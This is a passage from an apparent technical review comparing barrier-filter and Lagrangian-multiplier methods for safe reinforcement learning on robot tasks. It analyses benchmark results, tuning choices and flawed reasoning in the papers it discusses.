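*Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) compares a barrier filter, which uses a fitted model, with a Lagrangian baseline and a penalty baseline. The filter is part of a method called Robust Koopman-CBF SAC and doesn't need equations of motion. It projects the learner's actions onto a safe set, as do earlier barrier layers such as those of Cheng and colleagues and of Emam and colleagues (2022).

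It represents the state by a longer list of numbers, z, which contains the original coordinates and 32 bell-shaped functions of them. The hope is that z changes almost linearly even when the original state doesn't (this is the idea behind Koopman methods). The prediction is then

z(next) ≈ A·z + B·a

where a is the action. Kushwaha and Biron fit the matrices A and B by regression on 10,000 transitions from random actions. They use barrier functions that are linear in z, with h = c·z + d, so the barrier condition is linear in the action and the filter only has to solve a quadratic programme.

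Since the model will be wrong to some extent, the filter adds a safety margin ρ:

h(predicted next) ≥ (1 − η) · h(now) + ρ

The margin ρ is the 95th percentile of the error in the predicted h on 2,000 held-out transitions. Whenever the actual error is at most ρ, the true h satisfies the ordinary barrier condition. Only errors that affect h matter, so for a walking robot with a speed limit, the model can be badly wrong about a knee angle as long as it predicts the speed well.

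The margin ρ makes the filter more cautious. The robot can keep h constant only if h ≥ (1 − η)h + ρ, or h ≥ ρ/η. The delivery robot from the first section moves 2.5 times as fast as its model predicts. If the data come from random speeds between −1 and 1 m/s, the largest error in one 0.1 s step is 0.15 m, and the 95th percentile is 0.1425 m. With the 95th percentile as ρ and η = 0.5, the robot settles 0.285 m from the forbidden zone. It no longer drives 2.5 cm into the zone, but it can't use any route that passes closer than 0.285 m.

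The margin also doesn't guarantee safety for a whole episode. One held-out transition in twenty has an error larger than ρ, although many of these errors may be harmless because h is higher than predicted or the state is far from the boundary. A bigger problem is that the data come from random actions, and the trained policy visits other states. Kushwaha and Biron acknowledge that this generally invalidates the statistical guarantee during learning, and they recommend monitoring the actual errors.

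The learner is SAC, which records the executed actions, and an extra penalty discourages the policy from proposing actions that break the filter's condition. The baselines are plain SAC, SAC with a penalty of 1 and SAC-Lagrangian. Each method uses three seeds and ten test episodes per evaluation, and trains for 500,000 steps on the quadrotor and a million on the walking robots. The data for fitting the model add little more than 2% to these budgets, so unequal data can't explain much of the difference between methods. The table below gives the final policy's return and violation rate.

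| Task | Koopman barrier filter | SAC-Lagrangian | SAC with penalty | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor, stabilization | 195.5 / 0.4% | 196.3 / 0.5% | 195.3 / 0.3% | 196.0 / 0.6% |
| Quadrotor, tracking | 170.6 / 0.4% | 194.3 / 1.5% | 192.7 / 0.7% | 195.8 / 12.5% |
| Walker | 2,607 / 37.0% | 2,801 / 3.3% | 2,826 / 13.1% | 3,803 / 77.8% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,290 / 82.8% | 6,781 / 97.7% | 7,267 / 97.8% | 7,741 / 97.9% |

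The quadrotor must stay above a minimum altitude. Walker and HalfCheetah, two simulated legged robots from Safety-Gymnasium, must stay below a speed limit. The study also includes two cart-pole tasks, where the filter's reported violation rate is zero.

### The quadrotor and the composite barrier

On quadrotor stabilization, the methods perform almost the same. On tracking, the filter has the lowest violation rate, 0.4% against 1.5% for SAC-Lagrangian. Kushwaha and Biron emphasise a 96.8% reduction relative to plain SAC. The reduction is only about 43% relative to the simple penalty, which violates the constraint on 0.7% of steps, and the filter's reported cost on this task is as high as plain SAC's.

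The filter also has the lowest return, and its returns have a standard deviation of 32.1, compared with about 1 for the other methods. With only three seeds, one bad run could be responsible. For example, two runs near 190 and one near 130 would give about the same mean and standard deviation. Kushwaha and Biron attribute the variation to aggressive manoeuvres in which no allowed action meets the condition, so the filter has to use slack.

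The result depends on the choice of barrier function. The height above the minimum, y − y_min, is the obvious choice, but thrust has almost no effect on the predicted height one step ahead because it changes the vertical speed first. Control engineers say that such a constraint has relative degree 2, meaning that the action appears only in the second derivative of the height. The filter would predict that the quadrotor was about to sink too low, but according to its model, no action could prevent it.

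Kushwaha and Biron therefore use a composite barrier:

h = α · (y − y_min) + β · (vertical speed)

with positive weights α and β. If both weights are 1, a quadrotor 0.5 m above the minimum may descend at up to 0.5 m/s, and one 0.1 m above it at up to 0.1 m/s. The allowed descent slows to zero as the height approaches the minimum. A full guarantee would also require enough thrust to slow down this quickly. The composite barrier increases the effect of the action on h by a factor of 40, from 5.47 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.21 × 10⁻³ per unit of action.

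The same problem probably ruined the barrier filter in Cao and colleagues' study. A better model of the dynamics would not have solved the problem in either case, because it lies in the choice of h. Oddly, Kushwaha and Biron's cart-pole barrier also uses only the cart's position.

Even with the composite barrier, the filter is softer than it looks. It minimises half the squared change to the action plus 10,000 times the squared slack. Suppose that the proposed action misses the condition by some amount, and that a unit of action changes h by g. If the action limits don't interfere, the filter corrects this share of the shortfall and covers the rest with slack:

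20,000g² / ( 1 + 20,000g² )

With g = 2.21 × 10⁻³, the filter corrects only about 9% of the shortfall, even if an allowed action could remove all of it. A slack weight of about 10⁷ would bring the correction to 99%.

This also limits the paper's safety theorem, which requires zero slack. With a quadratic slack penalty, slack is positive whenever the barrier condition forces the filter to change an action, so the theorem covers only steps where the filter makes no correction. The diagnostics show almost no slack on the quadrotor tasks, so the final policy must have been proposing actions that already met the condition. This suggests that its low violation rate comes more from training than from corrections at test time.

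An exact model doesn't produce safe behaviour by itself. The quadrotor experiments include LQR, a classical linear controller that uses the exact equations of motion. In a single run per task, it broke the altitude constraint on 64% of steps during stabilization and 70% during tracking. Standard LQR minimises a weighted sum of errors and control effort, with no limit on the state.

### Walker and HalfCheetah

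The ranking changes on Walker, where the Lagrangian learner is unsafe on 3.3% of steps and the filtered learner on 37.0%. The Lagrangian learner also has a slightly higher return. The filtered learner's violation rate varies widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 22.6 percentage points, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

The HalfCheetah results are less informative. No method came close to solving the safety problem. The filter reduced the share of steps that broke the speed limit only from 97.9% to 82.8%, and the return fell by 70%, from 7,741 to 2,290. The Lagrangian learner and the penalty baseline barely differ from plain SAC, so evidently neither the multiplier nor the penalty had much influence on the policy.

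Kushwaha and Biron blame the fitted model. When a foot hits the ground, the robot's speed changes abruptly, and a linear model with smooth features predicts this change poorly. The margin ρ is about 0.001 on the quadrotor, but 0.698 on Walker and 1.782 on HalfCheetah. With η = 0.9, Walker can hold a steady speed only if that speed is at least 0.78 below the limit (in the units of h), and HalfCheetah only if its speed is at least 1.98 below. Adding features didn't reduce the error much.

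Kushwaha and Biron's explanation is convincing up to this point, but the next step, about a robot that is already speeding, looks wrong. They note that the right-hand side of the condition becomes negative if h is low enough, and conclude that every action then satisfies the condition trivially, which switches the filter off. But the left-hand side, the predicted next h, is also negative when the robot is far above the limit, and the condition holds only if it is at least as large as the right-hand side.

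On Walker, the minimum value of h is −7.81. With η = 0.9 and ρ = 0.698, the condition becomes

h(predicted next) ≥ 0.1 × (−7.81) + 0.698 = −0.083

On HalfCheetah, h falls to −18.82, and by the same calculation, the next value must be at least −0.10. The robot would have to lose almost all its excess speed in one step. A legged robot can't brake that hard, so the condition is impossible to meet rather than trivial.

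Smaller violations are no easier to correct. If h is −1 on Walker, the right-hand side is 0.598, so the robot must be well below the speed limit by the next step. The right-hand side is negative only when h is below −ρ/(1 − η), which is −6.98 on Walker and −17.82 on HalfCheetah. These values are close to the worst speeds in the experiments, so the case that supposedly disables the filter should also be fairly rare.

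Two other findings support the explanation that the condition can't be met. Both robots have high slack rates, but a condition that every action satisfied would need no slack. The filtered learner also lost return on HalfCheetah, which Kushwaha and Biron attribute to the penalty on proposed actions that break the condition. The penalty and the filter use the same condition, so if every action satisfied it, the penalty would be zero and couldn't reduce the return. If the condition can't be met, the penalty is always positive and pushes the policy towards lower speeds, while the filter relies on slack. The filtered learner on HalfCheetah may then have behaved mostly like a penalty baseline.

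Kushwaha and Biron make the same mistake elsewhere in the paper. To cover two barriers over 1,000 steps with 98% probability, they calculate that the error may exceed the margin only once in 100,000 steps. They can't estimate such a rare error from 2,000 transitions, so their formula sets ρ to infinity. They write that this makes the constraint trivially satisfied, but no action can make h infinite. They recognise infeasibility as a separate problem when h is positive and ρ is large, but the calculation suggests that it is the main problem when h is negative too.

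The fix depends on the cause of the failure. If the filter were switching itself off, one could add a rule for returning to the safe set. If it is requiring something the robot cannot do, a more gradual recovery condition would make more sense, ideally with a barrier that starts slowing the robot earlier. Both changes would still need a model that can predict the effect of ground contact.

### Making the filter stricter

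Kushwaha and Biron also varied η on Walker. A lower η makes the condition stricter, so one might expect fewer violations.

| η | Seeds | Return | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 | 2,607 | 37.0% |
| 0.7 | 1 | about 26 | 6.7% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3,405 | 84.5% |

At η = 0.7, the filter changes the action on 85% of steps, and the policy never learns to walk properly. Some episodes are short and cautious, while others fail catastrophically. The violation rate of 6.7% is about half that of the penalty baseline, but only because the robot hardly moves and so rarely exceeds the speed limit. Kushwaha and Biron call the low rate misleading for this reason.

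At η = 0.5, the strictest setting, the robot is speeding most of the time, but the filter intervenes on only 6.2% of steps. Kushwaha and Biron explain that the condition is impossible to meet on most steps, so the slack relaxes it. The policy then learns to run almost as if there were no filter, and its violation rate is higher than that of plain SAC.

It's hard to see why a moderate change in η would reduce the intervention rate from 85% to 6.2%. At h = 1, the required next value rises only from 0.998 to 1.198. With one seed per setting, chance could account for much of the difference. Kushwaha and Biron describe 0.9 as the only stable one of the three settings, but they didn't test higher values, which would have been a natural choice if the condition was too strict.

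The timing of the evaluation also matters, because a speed constraint tests a filter only once the policy can move fast enough to break it. After 150,000 steps, all three settings looked safe because Walker hadn't yet learned to move fast. The differences appeared only later in the million-step runs.

### How well the prediction error explains the results

Kushwaha and Biron propose ρ as a diagnostic that engineers can compute before training. In their experiments, the violation rate rises with ρ, from the cart-pole (0.0009) and the quadrotor (0.0013) to Walker and HalfCheetah. The check takes little effort, and a large ρ would be a good reason to distrust the filter.

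But the evidence that ρ predicts success is weak. The values form two clusters, one of simple machines with limits on position or height and the other of legged robots with many joints and a speed limit. These tasks differ in much more than prediction error. ρ also has the units of h, so measuring the cart's position in millimetres instead of metres would raise ρ from 0.0009 to 0.9, more than Walker's value, without changing the difficulty of the task. A useful diagnostic would compare ρ with the usual size of h and with how much one action can change h.

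Kaypak and colleagues derive a bound that makes this dependence clearer. PECTS plans ahead instead of filtering one action at a time. It simulates many action sequences in learned models, discards those that break a learned barrier condition, and executes the first action of the best remaining sequence. The true system then satisfies

E[ h(next) ] ≥ κ · h(now) + ν − L · ( ε₁ + ε₂ )

where κ corresponds to 1 − η, and ν is how far the chosen action exceeds the condition in the model. L is an upper limit on how steeply h can change with the state, while ε₁ and ε₂ limit the model's errors in the mean and spread of the next state. The action still meets the true condition if ν is at least L · (ε₁ + ε₂). A steep barrier function turns a small error in the state into a large error in h, so Kaypak and colleagues train theirs with a built-in limit on its slope.

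The same error can also require a much larger h in one method than in another. In PECTS, κ is 0.95 and L is 1. If the combined model error is 0.01, the robot needs 0.05h ≥ 0.01 to hold h constant despite this error, so h must be at least 0.2, before any allowance for random motion. That is a fifth of the maximum h, because the network's output lies between −1 and 1. With η = 0.9, as in the Koopman filter, an h of about 0.011 would be enough. A small η helps when the error is proportional to the speed, as with the delivery robot, but it requires a larger distance from the boundary when the error has a fixed size.

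A direct test would change only the model and keep the robot, the barrier function and the learner the same. Cheng and colleagues' pendulum test covers only one size of model error. The point-on-a-line test in the FAITH study comes closer, because it compares an exact barrier filter with one whose model wrongly allows instant changes of speed, but it also tests only one error.

To find the error size at which a Lagrangian learner becomes the better choice, one would gradually make the filter's model worse and compare the filtered learner at each error size with the same Lagrangian result. A Lagrangian learner that doesn't use the model would need training only once per seed, so most of the extra computation would go to retraining the filtered learner.

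### A barrier baseline without a model

*Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) seems to give an example of a barrier method with no model of the dynamics. It introduces RESPO, which estimates the probability of a future violation, and compares it with several baselines, including PPO-Lagrangian and one called CBF (for control barrier function). The experiments use five seeds and nine million steps for each method.

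The CBF baseline has a low reward and a high cost on two Safety Gym tasks: CarGoal, where a car drives to a goal among hazards and fragile objects, and PointButton, where a robot presses buttons while avoiding moving obstacles. On both tasks, PPO-Lagrangian has a fairly high reward, and its cost settles at the permitted threshold. In a version of HalfCheetah where the robot must not run too far to the left, the CBF baseline's cost is an order of magnitude above the range of the plot, while PPO-Lagrangian's cost stays well below its threshold.

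In the main text, however, Ganai and colleagues describe the CBF baseline as generally conservative, giving up reward to reduce cost. This is true of Reacher, where a robot arm avoids an unsafe region, and of DroneCircle, where a drone flies in a circle between two boundaries. In BallRun, where a ball must stay within a speed limit, the baseline has very few violations and gets somewhat more reward than the weakest methods, which include PPO-Lagrangian. But according to their appendix, the description doesn't fit the two Safety Gym tasks or HalfCheetah.

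None of these results is about filtering, because the baseline doesn't correct any actions. It uses a Lagrange multiplier to enforce

(rate of change of h) + 0.2h ≤ 0

where h is the benchmark's cost, zero in safe states and positive during a violation. The baseline shares its code base with PPO-Lagrangian.

The constraint also gives no warning, because h is zero throughout the safe region and the expression stays at zero until the step when the robot enters an unsafe state.

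It may not even differ much from an ordinary cost. Suppose the robot spends m steps in a forbidden zone, with a cost of 1 on each. Entering the zone contributes 1 to the constraint, each further step inside contributes 0.2, and leaving contributes −0.8. The total is 1 + 0.2(m − 1) − 0.8 = 0.2m. If the learner adds up these contributions over an episode, then, apart from discounting, it constrains 0.2 times the number of unsafe steps. If it counts only the positive ones, it penalizes entering the zone more than staying there, but still only after the robot has entered. Ganai and colleagues don't specify which version they use.

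The two baselines also face different limits, since PPO-Lagrangian may incur some cost and the CBF constraint allows none. When Ganai and colleagues set PPO-Lagrangian's threshold to zero in a separate test, it had few violations, but its reward was also close to zero. The stricter limit could therefore explain much of the CBF baseline's low reward, but not its high cost.

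## Barrier conditions enforced by Lagrange multipliers

ISSA's advantage over PPO-Lagrangian could come from its filter or from its constraint, which is a per-step condition on a safety index rather than a limit on total cost. Most comparisons of barrier-based and Lagrangian methods change both at once. A few methods separate the two by keeping the per-step condition but enforcing it with a Lagrange multiplier instead of a filter. If such a method becomes as safe as one with a filter, the condition probably matters more than the filter.

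### A multiplier for each state

A per-step condition applies separately in every state, but an ordinary Lagrangian method has only one multiplier. Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, therefore train a neural network that gives each state s its own multiplier λ(s). If V(s) is the expected reward from s onwards and V_C(s) the expected discounted cost, the two objectives are

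single multiplier: E[ V(s) ] − λ · ( E[ V_C(s) ] − d )

FAC: E[ V(s) − λ(s) · ( V_C(s) − d ) ]

where E is an average over starting states.

Suppose half of all episodes start at A, with an expected cost of 2, and half at B, with an expected cost of 18. The limit d is 10. The average cost equals the limit, so a single multiplier stops changing. FAC has a separate multiplier for each state, so low cost from A can't make up for high cost from B. λ(B) keeps rising because the cost from B is 8 above the limit, while λ(A) falls towards zero.

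In some states no policy can keep the cost below d, for example when a car is already too close to an obstacle to brake in time. λ(s) grows without limit in these states, so the network that outputs λ(s) also identifies them.

FAC's own constraint is still cumulative. In the Safety Gym tests, the limit d is 10, which at a discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to being unsafe on 10% of steps. The table gives the final return, the violation rate, and the number of test episodes out of 100 with more than 10% unsafe steps.

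| Task | FAC | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointButton | 17.1 / 6.4% / 3 | 18.8 / 10.5% / 52 | 20.5 / 11.1% / 66 | 25.7 / 13.2% / 73 |
| CarGoal | 7.5 / 6.1% / 8 | 12.5 / 12.3% / 69 | 11.0 / 9.8% / 47 | 18.6 / 16.7% / 77 |

The Lagrangian baselines average close to the 10% limit, so, as expected, about half of their episodes exceed it. FAC has far fewer episodes over the limit, partly because its average is well below it. A 1,000-step episode with 100 unsafe steps would still meet the limit.

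Ma and colleagues also give a theorem that FAC's best achievable reward is at least as high as with a single multiplier. But they prove that any policy that meets the limit from each starting state also meets it on average, so the single-multiplier problem allows every policy that FAC's problem allows. If a safe policy exists from every starting state, both theorems can hold only if the best rewards are equal. In the table, FAC has the lowest return on both tasks.

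FAC builds on SAC here, while the baselines build on TRPO and PPO, so the learner may explain some of the difference. Comparisons that use the same learner give mixed results. FAC had a lower final violation rate than the ordinary Lagrangian method on four of SafeRL-Kit's six tasks, but its cost was twice TRPO-Lagrangian's on GUARD's Goal task with the Ant.

*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested SAC with a single multiplier and with FAC's multiplier network, using eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks and five seeds. Both versions oscillated strongly during training. On the harder button-pressing tasks, the single multiplier led to severe violations, while FAC's network made the policy too cautious.

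They trace FAC's instability to the network. Raising the multiplier at a hazard also raises it in safe states nearby, because the network generalises. Once the policy avoids the hazard, the training data contain fewer examples from there, and the network can forget the penalty. Their own method, SAC-ALaM, adds a quadratic penalty that responds to violations immediately. It also calculates a target for each state,

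max( λ(s) + ρ · F(s), 0 )

where F(s) is the predicted future cost and ρ the weight of the penalty, and fits the network to this target. SAC-ALaM had the best overall balance of return and cost. Training oscillated more when Zhang and colleagues replaced the fitting step with FAC's gradient update, so the way of training the network evidently matters.

Their comparison also includes feasible policy iteration, which Yang, Zheng and colleagues (*Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2023) designed to increase reward where the policy is already safe and to reduce violations elsewhere. It too was overly cautious on the button tasks.

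Zhang and colleagues also plotted the multipliers for a robot at different speeds. SAC-ALaM's multiplier rises around a hazard as the robot moves faster, which is consistent with its longer braking distance. FAC's network rates almost everything as dangerous at high speed. SAC-ALaM therefore learned something similar to the speed term that engineers add to a safety index by hand, and it did so from costs alone.

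### Changing only the safety index

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy*, replace FAC's cumulative cost with the safety-index condition that ISSA enforces with a filter. The learner maximises

E[ V(s) − λ(s) · ( φ(next) − max( φ(now) − η, 0 ) ) ]

A network learns from past transitions how an action changes the index, so the method needs neither equations of motion nor a simulator it can query. The robot does have to measure its distance from the obstacle and how fast that distance is changing. The index extends the one from the ISSA experiments with an exponent n:

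φ = σ + d_minⁿ − dⁿ − k · (rate of change of d)

where d is the distance to the obstacle and d_min the minimum safe distance.

The experiments compare three versions of the learner. One uses the plain distance index, φ = d_min − d, and another uses a hand-designed index with an approach-speed term. The third, FAC-SIS, starts with an imperfect index and adjusts its parameters σ, k and n during training to reduce how much the policy violates the barrier condition. The baselines are TRPO-Lagrangian, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, all with a cost threshold of zero. The tests cover six Safety Gym settings with five seeds each, and the paper reports the results as learning curves.

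The plain distance index was the least safe of all the methods, including the baselines with a cumulative constraint. The hand-designed index did not eliminate violations with obstacles of size 0.30. Only FAC-SIS reached zero violations in every setting, and the three baselines had violations in all of them. FAC-SIS earned about as much reward as the other methods on the pushing task but less on the goal task.

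A per-step condition is therefore not automatically safer than a cumulative limit. The plain index ignores speed, like the barrier filter in Cao and colleagues' cart-pole task. The multiplier keeps rising, but the policy gets almost no information about which action would help. A cumulative cost gives it more, because it can penalize an action for a violation many steps later. A per-step condition covers only the next step, so the index has to reflect danger before a violation occurs.

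The hand-designed index did worse than the learned one, which is more surprising because the hand-designed index is more cautious. Another test gives a possible reason. Ma and colleagues simulated a robot near a hazard of radius 0.5, with 100 runs for each index, and counted a run as successful if the robot stayed out of the hazard and always had an action that met the condition. They included a fourth index, which follows the design rule from the ISSA work.

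| Index | σ, k, n | Minimum distance when stationary | Braking needed at a speed of 1 | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain distance | 0, 0, 1 | 0.50 | No braking is enough | 0% |
| Hand-designed | 0.3, 1, 2 | 0.74 | 2.5 | 70% |
| Learned | 0.096, 0.78, 1.15 | 0.59 | 1.5 | 99% |
| ISSA design rule | 0.04, 1, 2 | 0.54 | 2.3 | 100% |

The distance and braking columns follow from the formula, for a robot heading straight at the hazard. When it approaches at speed v, the term −dⁿ raises the index at a rate of n · dⁿ⁻¹ · v, and braking at a rate a lowers it by k · a. To stop the index from rising, the robot therefore has to brake at

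a = n · dⁿ⁻¹ · v / k

The larger σ of the hand-designed index makes the condition bind further from the hazard, where d² changes faster, so the robot has to brake harder. The robot never entered the hazard with this index, but in 30 of the 100 runs it reached a state where no action met the condition. The harder braking probably explains some of these failures. The learned index requires less braking, mainly because its exponent is smaller.

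FAC-SIS still relies on human knowledge, because the designers chose the form of the index, including the speed term, and training adjusts only three numbers. The comparison with the baselines doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint, because FAC-SIS also differs from TRPO-Lagrangian in its learner and number of multipliers, and the study doesn't include FAC with an ordinary cumulative cost and a limit of zero. The comparison among the three indices is much better controlled, because the learner and the type of multiplier stay the same. The index alone made the difference between the worst safety in the study and no violations in the final policy.

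### Replacing the filter with a multiplier

We can measure what the filter adds by keeping the safety-index condition and changing how the learner enforces it. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021) come close to doing this in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, SSAC, enforces the condition with a state-dependent multiplier and uses the index from the last row of the table. They compare it with PPO-ISSA, which enforces the same kind of condition with a filter, and with TRPO-Lagrangian, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO at a cost threshold of zero. The tests use a point-shaped robot in four Safety Gym settings, with five seeds each.

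SSAC had a few violations early in training but none after it converged, while the Lagrangian baselines and CPO continued to have a small number. The accumulated cost rate, the total cost divided by the number of steps so far, fell to zero for SSAC and stayed positive for these baselines. This measure can make early violations look less important than they were. A learner with 500 unsafe steps in its first 100,000 and none afterwards has a rate of 0.5% after 100,000 steps but 0.05% after a million.

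Ma and colleagues argue that a policy can't learn to stay at zero violations from a 0-or-1 cost, because the learner gradually loses its information about danger once violations stop. A single multiplier never falls when the threshold is zero, so the problem is more likely to be in the network that predicts costs. The safety index changes even while the robot is safe, so SSAC can keep learning which actions lead towards an obstacle.

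SSAC and PPO-ISSA earned similar rewards. The Lagrangian baselines and CPO earned more than SSAC, but Ma and colleagues note that some of them drove through hazards. In these tests, SSAC's multiplier worked about as well as ISSA's filter once the policy had converged. The filter's clearest advantage is early in training, because ISSA had no violations at any point in its own experiments.

PPO-ISSA learned more slowly than SSAC. Ma and colleagues suggest that SSAC's early violations gave it more useful data, which would support the concern that a filter can block exploration. But SSAC builds on SAC, which needs less new data than PPO, and that difference alone could explain the slower learning.

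Ma and colleagues also trained SSAC to drive a car through a simulated intersection. They could not test PPO-ISSA there because the traffic simulator cannot return vehicles to an earlier state, which ISSA requires. SSAC had lower costs than the Lagrangian baselines and CPO, but its cost rate remained at about 0.5%. They attribute the remaining costs to the simulator, in which other vehicles occasionally hit the car after it has stopped. The experiment shows that a multiplier is usable in some environments where the ISSA filter is not.

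### Constraining the worst moment

A safety index needs a speed term because it has to predict danger from the current state. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, have the learner estimate the danger directly. Their method, RCRL, uses a function h that is positive in unsafe states, the opposite of the usual barrier convention, and learns the worst value that h will reach under the current policy:

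V_h(s) = max( h(s), V_h(next) )

A state-dependent multiplier then enforces V_h(s) ≤ 0. Suppose the earlier robot, which needs 0.5 m to stop, is heading for a forbidden zone 0.3 m away. If h is the depth inside the zone, h is now −0.3 m, so the robot still counts as safe. But under any policy it will go at least 0.2 m into the zone, so V_h is at least 0.2 m and the constraint can't be met from this state. RCRL caps the multiplier to keep it from growing without bound.

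Yu and colleagues report that RCRL had better final performance and constraint satisfaction than both constrained learners and safe-control baselines in tests that include safe-control-gym and Safety Gym. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes RCRL as able to solve Safety Gym tasks with static hazards and obstacles. In the FAITH study, however, RCRL had violations on a car task, while FAITH's filter had none. This is a second comparison between a filter and a multiplier with similar constraints in which the filter was safer after training.

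State-wise constrained policy optimisation (SCPO) also limits the highest cost at any step of an episode, but by restricting policy updates, as CPO does. It turns this maximum into a sum, as *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains. The method records the highest cost so far and counts only increases above it. If the costs of four steps are 0, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, the increases are 0, 0.2, 0 and 0.3, which add up to the maximum of 0.5. SCPO can then limit the expected sum with techniques similar to those for cumulative costs.

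Unlike expected total cost, this constraint distinguishes between Policies A and B from the first section. Policy A is unsafe in every episode, so its expected maximum cost is 1. Policy B is unsafe in one episode out of ten, so its expected maximum cost is 0.1. But with a limit of 0.1, SCPO would still accept Policy B.

Zhao and colleagues therefore add the variance of the maximum. Their method, ASCPO, requires

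(expected maximum) + k · (variance of the maximum) ≤ w

Policy B has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so with k = 10 the left-hand side is 1.0, and the policy violates any limit below 1. ASCPO bounds the probability that the robot exceeds the limit but does not guarantee that it never will. Zhao and colleagues report that ASCPO handles state-wise constraints significantly better than existing methods on robot locomotion tasks.

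### The four combinations

The constraint and its enforcement give four combinations:

| Constraint | Filter: corrects the action before execution | Multiplier: executes the action and charges for it |
|---|---|---|
| Per-step condition or worst moment | ISSA; the barrier filters of Cheng and colleagues and of Yun and colleagues; Safety Layer; FAITH | FAC with a safety index; FAC-SIS; SSAC; RCRL |
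| Cumulative cost | USL | PPO-, TRPO- and SAC-Lagrangian; original FAC; SAC-ALaM |

The distinction between the rows isn't sharp. If the expected future cost is zero from every state the robot visits, the robot never breaks the per-step constraint. SAC-ALaM's limit of 0.1 is close to zero, but FAC's limit of 10 is not. USL combines a filter with a penalty, and CPO, SCPO and ASCPO don't fit either column.

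None of these studies tests all four combinations on the same tasks. The SSAC study tests all but a filter on cumulative cost. SafeRL-Kit tests all but a multiplier on a per-step condition, though its per-step filter, Safety Layer, uses raw costs without a speed term. *Joint Synthesis* compares multipliers on a per-step condition with multipliers on cumulative cost, and the FAITH study compares a filter with a multiplier within the top row. The ISSA experiments by Zhao and colleagues and the experiments by Yun and colleagues compare per-step filters with multipliers on cumulative cost, so they change both factors at once.

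The SSAC study comes closest to separating the factors, but it tests the filter and the multiplier with different learners. Running ISSA's filter on SAC with SSAC's index would remove this difference. Adding SAC-Lagrangian with a threshold of zero would then show how much of SSAC's safety comes from its constraint and multiplier network and how much from its learner.

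## How the Lagrangian and penalty baselines are set up

A description such as "SAC-Lagrangian with a threshold of zero" leaves out the multiplier's initial value and learning rate. A penalty baseline also needs a penalty weight. These settings can change the number of violations several-fold, so a safety filter may outperform a baseline partly because the baseline was badly tuned.

### A threshold of zero and a threshold of 25

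After each batch of episodes, a standard Lagrangian method changes its multiplier by α · (J_C − d), without letting it fall below zero. With d = 0, the change is α · J_C. In most of these benchmarks a step costs either nothing or a positive amount, so J_C is never negative, and neither is its estimate from a batch. The multiplier therefore rises after every batch that contains a violation, stands still after every other batch, and never falls. After K updates it equals

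λ₀ + α · ( J₁ + J₂ + … + J_K )

where λ₀ is the starting value and J₁ to J_K are the average costs in the batches.

This is harmless if the violations stop for good, but a policy that adds noise to its actions may keep causing them. Suppose the delivery robot has switched to the detour at λ = 0.75, but noise makes it enter the zone for one step in every ten episodes. With α = 0.05, each update adds 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, so after 1,000 more updates λ is 5.75, although the robot is no less safe than before. At λ = 80, the expected penalty of 8 cancels the detour's reward, and the robot would do just as well by standing still. Reaching that point takes about 16,000 updates with α = 0.05, or 1,600 with α = 0.5. A multiplier that can't fall may be why PPO-Lagrangian earned almost no reward when Ganai and colleagues set its threshold to zero.

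If α is too small, the multiplier may still be too low when training ends. This could explain PPO-Lagrangian's remaining cost in the ISSA experiments, where the threshold was also zero. A plot of the multiplier would help distinguish a learner that needs more time from one that can't solve the task.

The common threshold of 25 per 1,000-step episode allows 2.5% of steps to be unsafe, if each unsafe step counts as 1, and the update pushes the learner towards using this allowance. A policy with no violations lowers the multiplier by 25α per update. With α = 0.05 that is 1.25, which would reduce the delivery robot's multiplier from 0.75 to zero in one update. The short route has only 3 unsafe steps, well within the limit, so the robot returns to it and stays there. This is the correct solution to the problem the learner was given, so the method can't be faulted for not reaching zero violations.

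### Where the multiplier starts

Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, point out that multipliers usually start small, so the early penalty is too weak to keep the policy away from actions with high reward and high cost. Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much the starting value matters. A simulated robot must reach a target among five obstacles. One version can move in any direction, while the other has to steer. The table gives the share of policies during training that met the cost limit, followed by the final return, averaged over five seeds.

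| Robot | Lagrangian, start at 0 | Lagrangian, start at 4 | CPO | RL-SGF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves in any direction | 26.7% / −53.0 | 85.4% / −55.5 | 99.9% / −41.3 | 99.96% / −40.0 |
| Has to steer | 2.2% / −60.5 | 83.3% / −60.7 | 99.7% / −61.5 | 99.8% / −48.0 |

RL-SGF, their own method, restricts each policy update so that the next policy should also meet the limit. It has no multiplier to initialise.

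Starting the multiplier at 4 instead of 0 greatly increases the share of safe policies and barely lowers the return, but significant violations occur with either start. The starting value probably matters because the multiplier's step size is only 0.001. If the expected cost stayed at 1, the multiplier would rise by 1.5 over the 1,500 updates of the simpler task, so it would not get from 0 to 4. The study doesn't report results for a larger step size or a higher start, and either might have improved the baseline.

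The cost limit in this study is zero, but the multiplier can still fall, because the cost is negative in safe states. An unsafe step costs 1 − β, and a safe step far from any obstacle costs about −β. If m of an episode's T steps are unsafe, the total cost without discounting can be as low as

m · (1 − β) − (T − m) · β = m − βT

A policy can therefore meet the limit with up to βT unsafe steps per episode on average. Episodes last about 50 steps, so this allows about 0.5 unsafe steps for the simpler robot (β = 0.01) and 2.5 for the one that steers (β = 0.05). The larger allowance is 5% of the episode, twice the share that a threshold of 25 permits in 1,000 steps. The actual allowances are smaller because safe steps near obstacles earn less credit, but a nominal limit of zero still doesn't guarantee a strict constraint.

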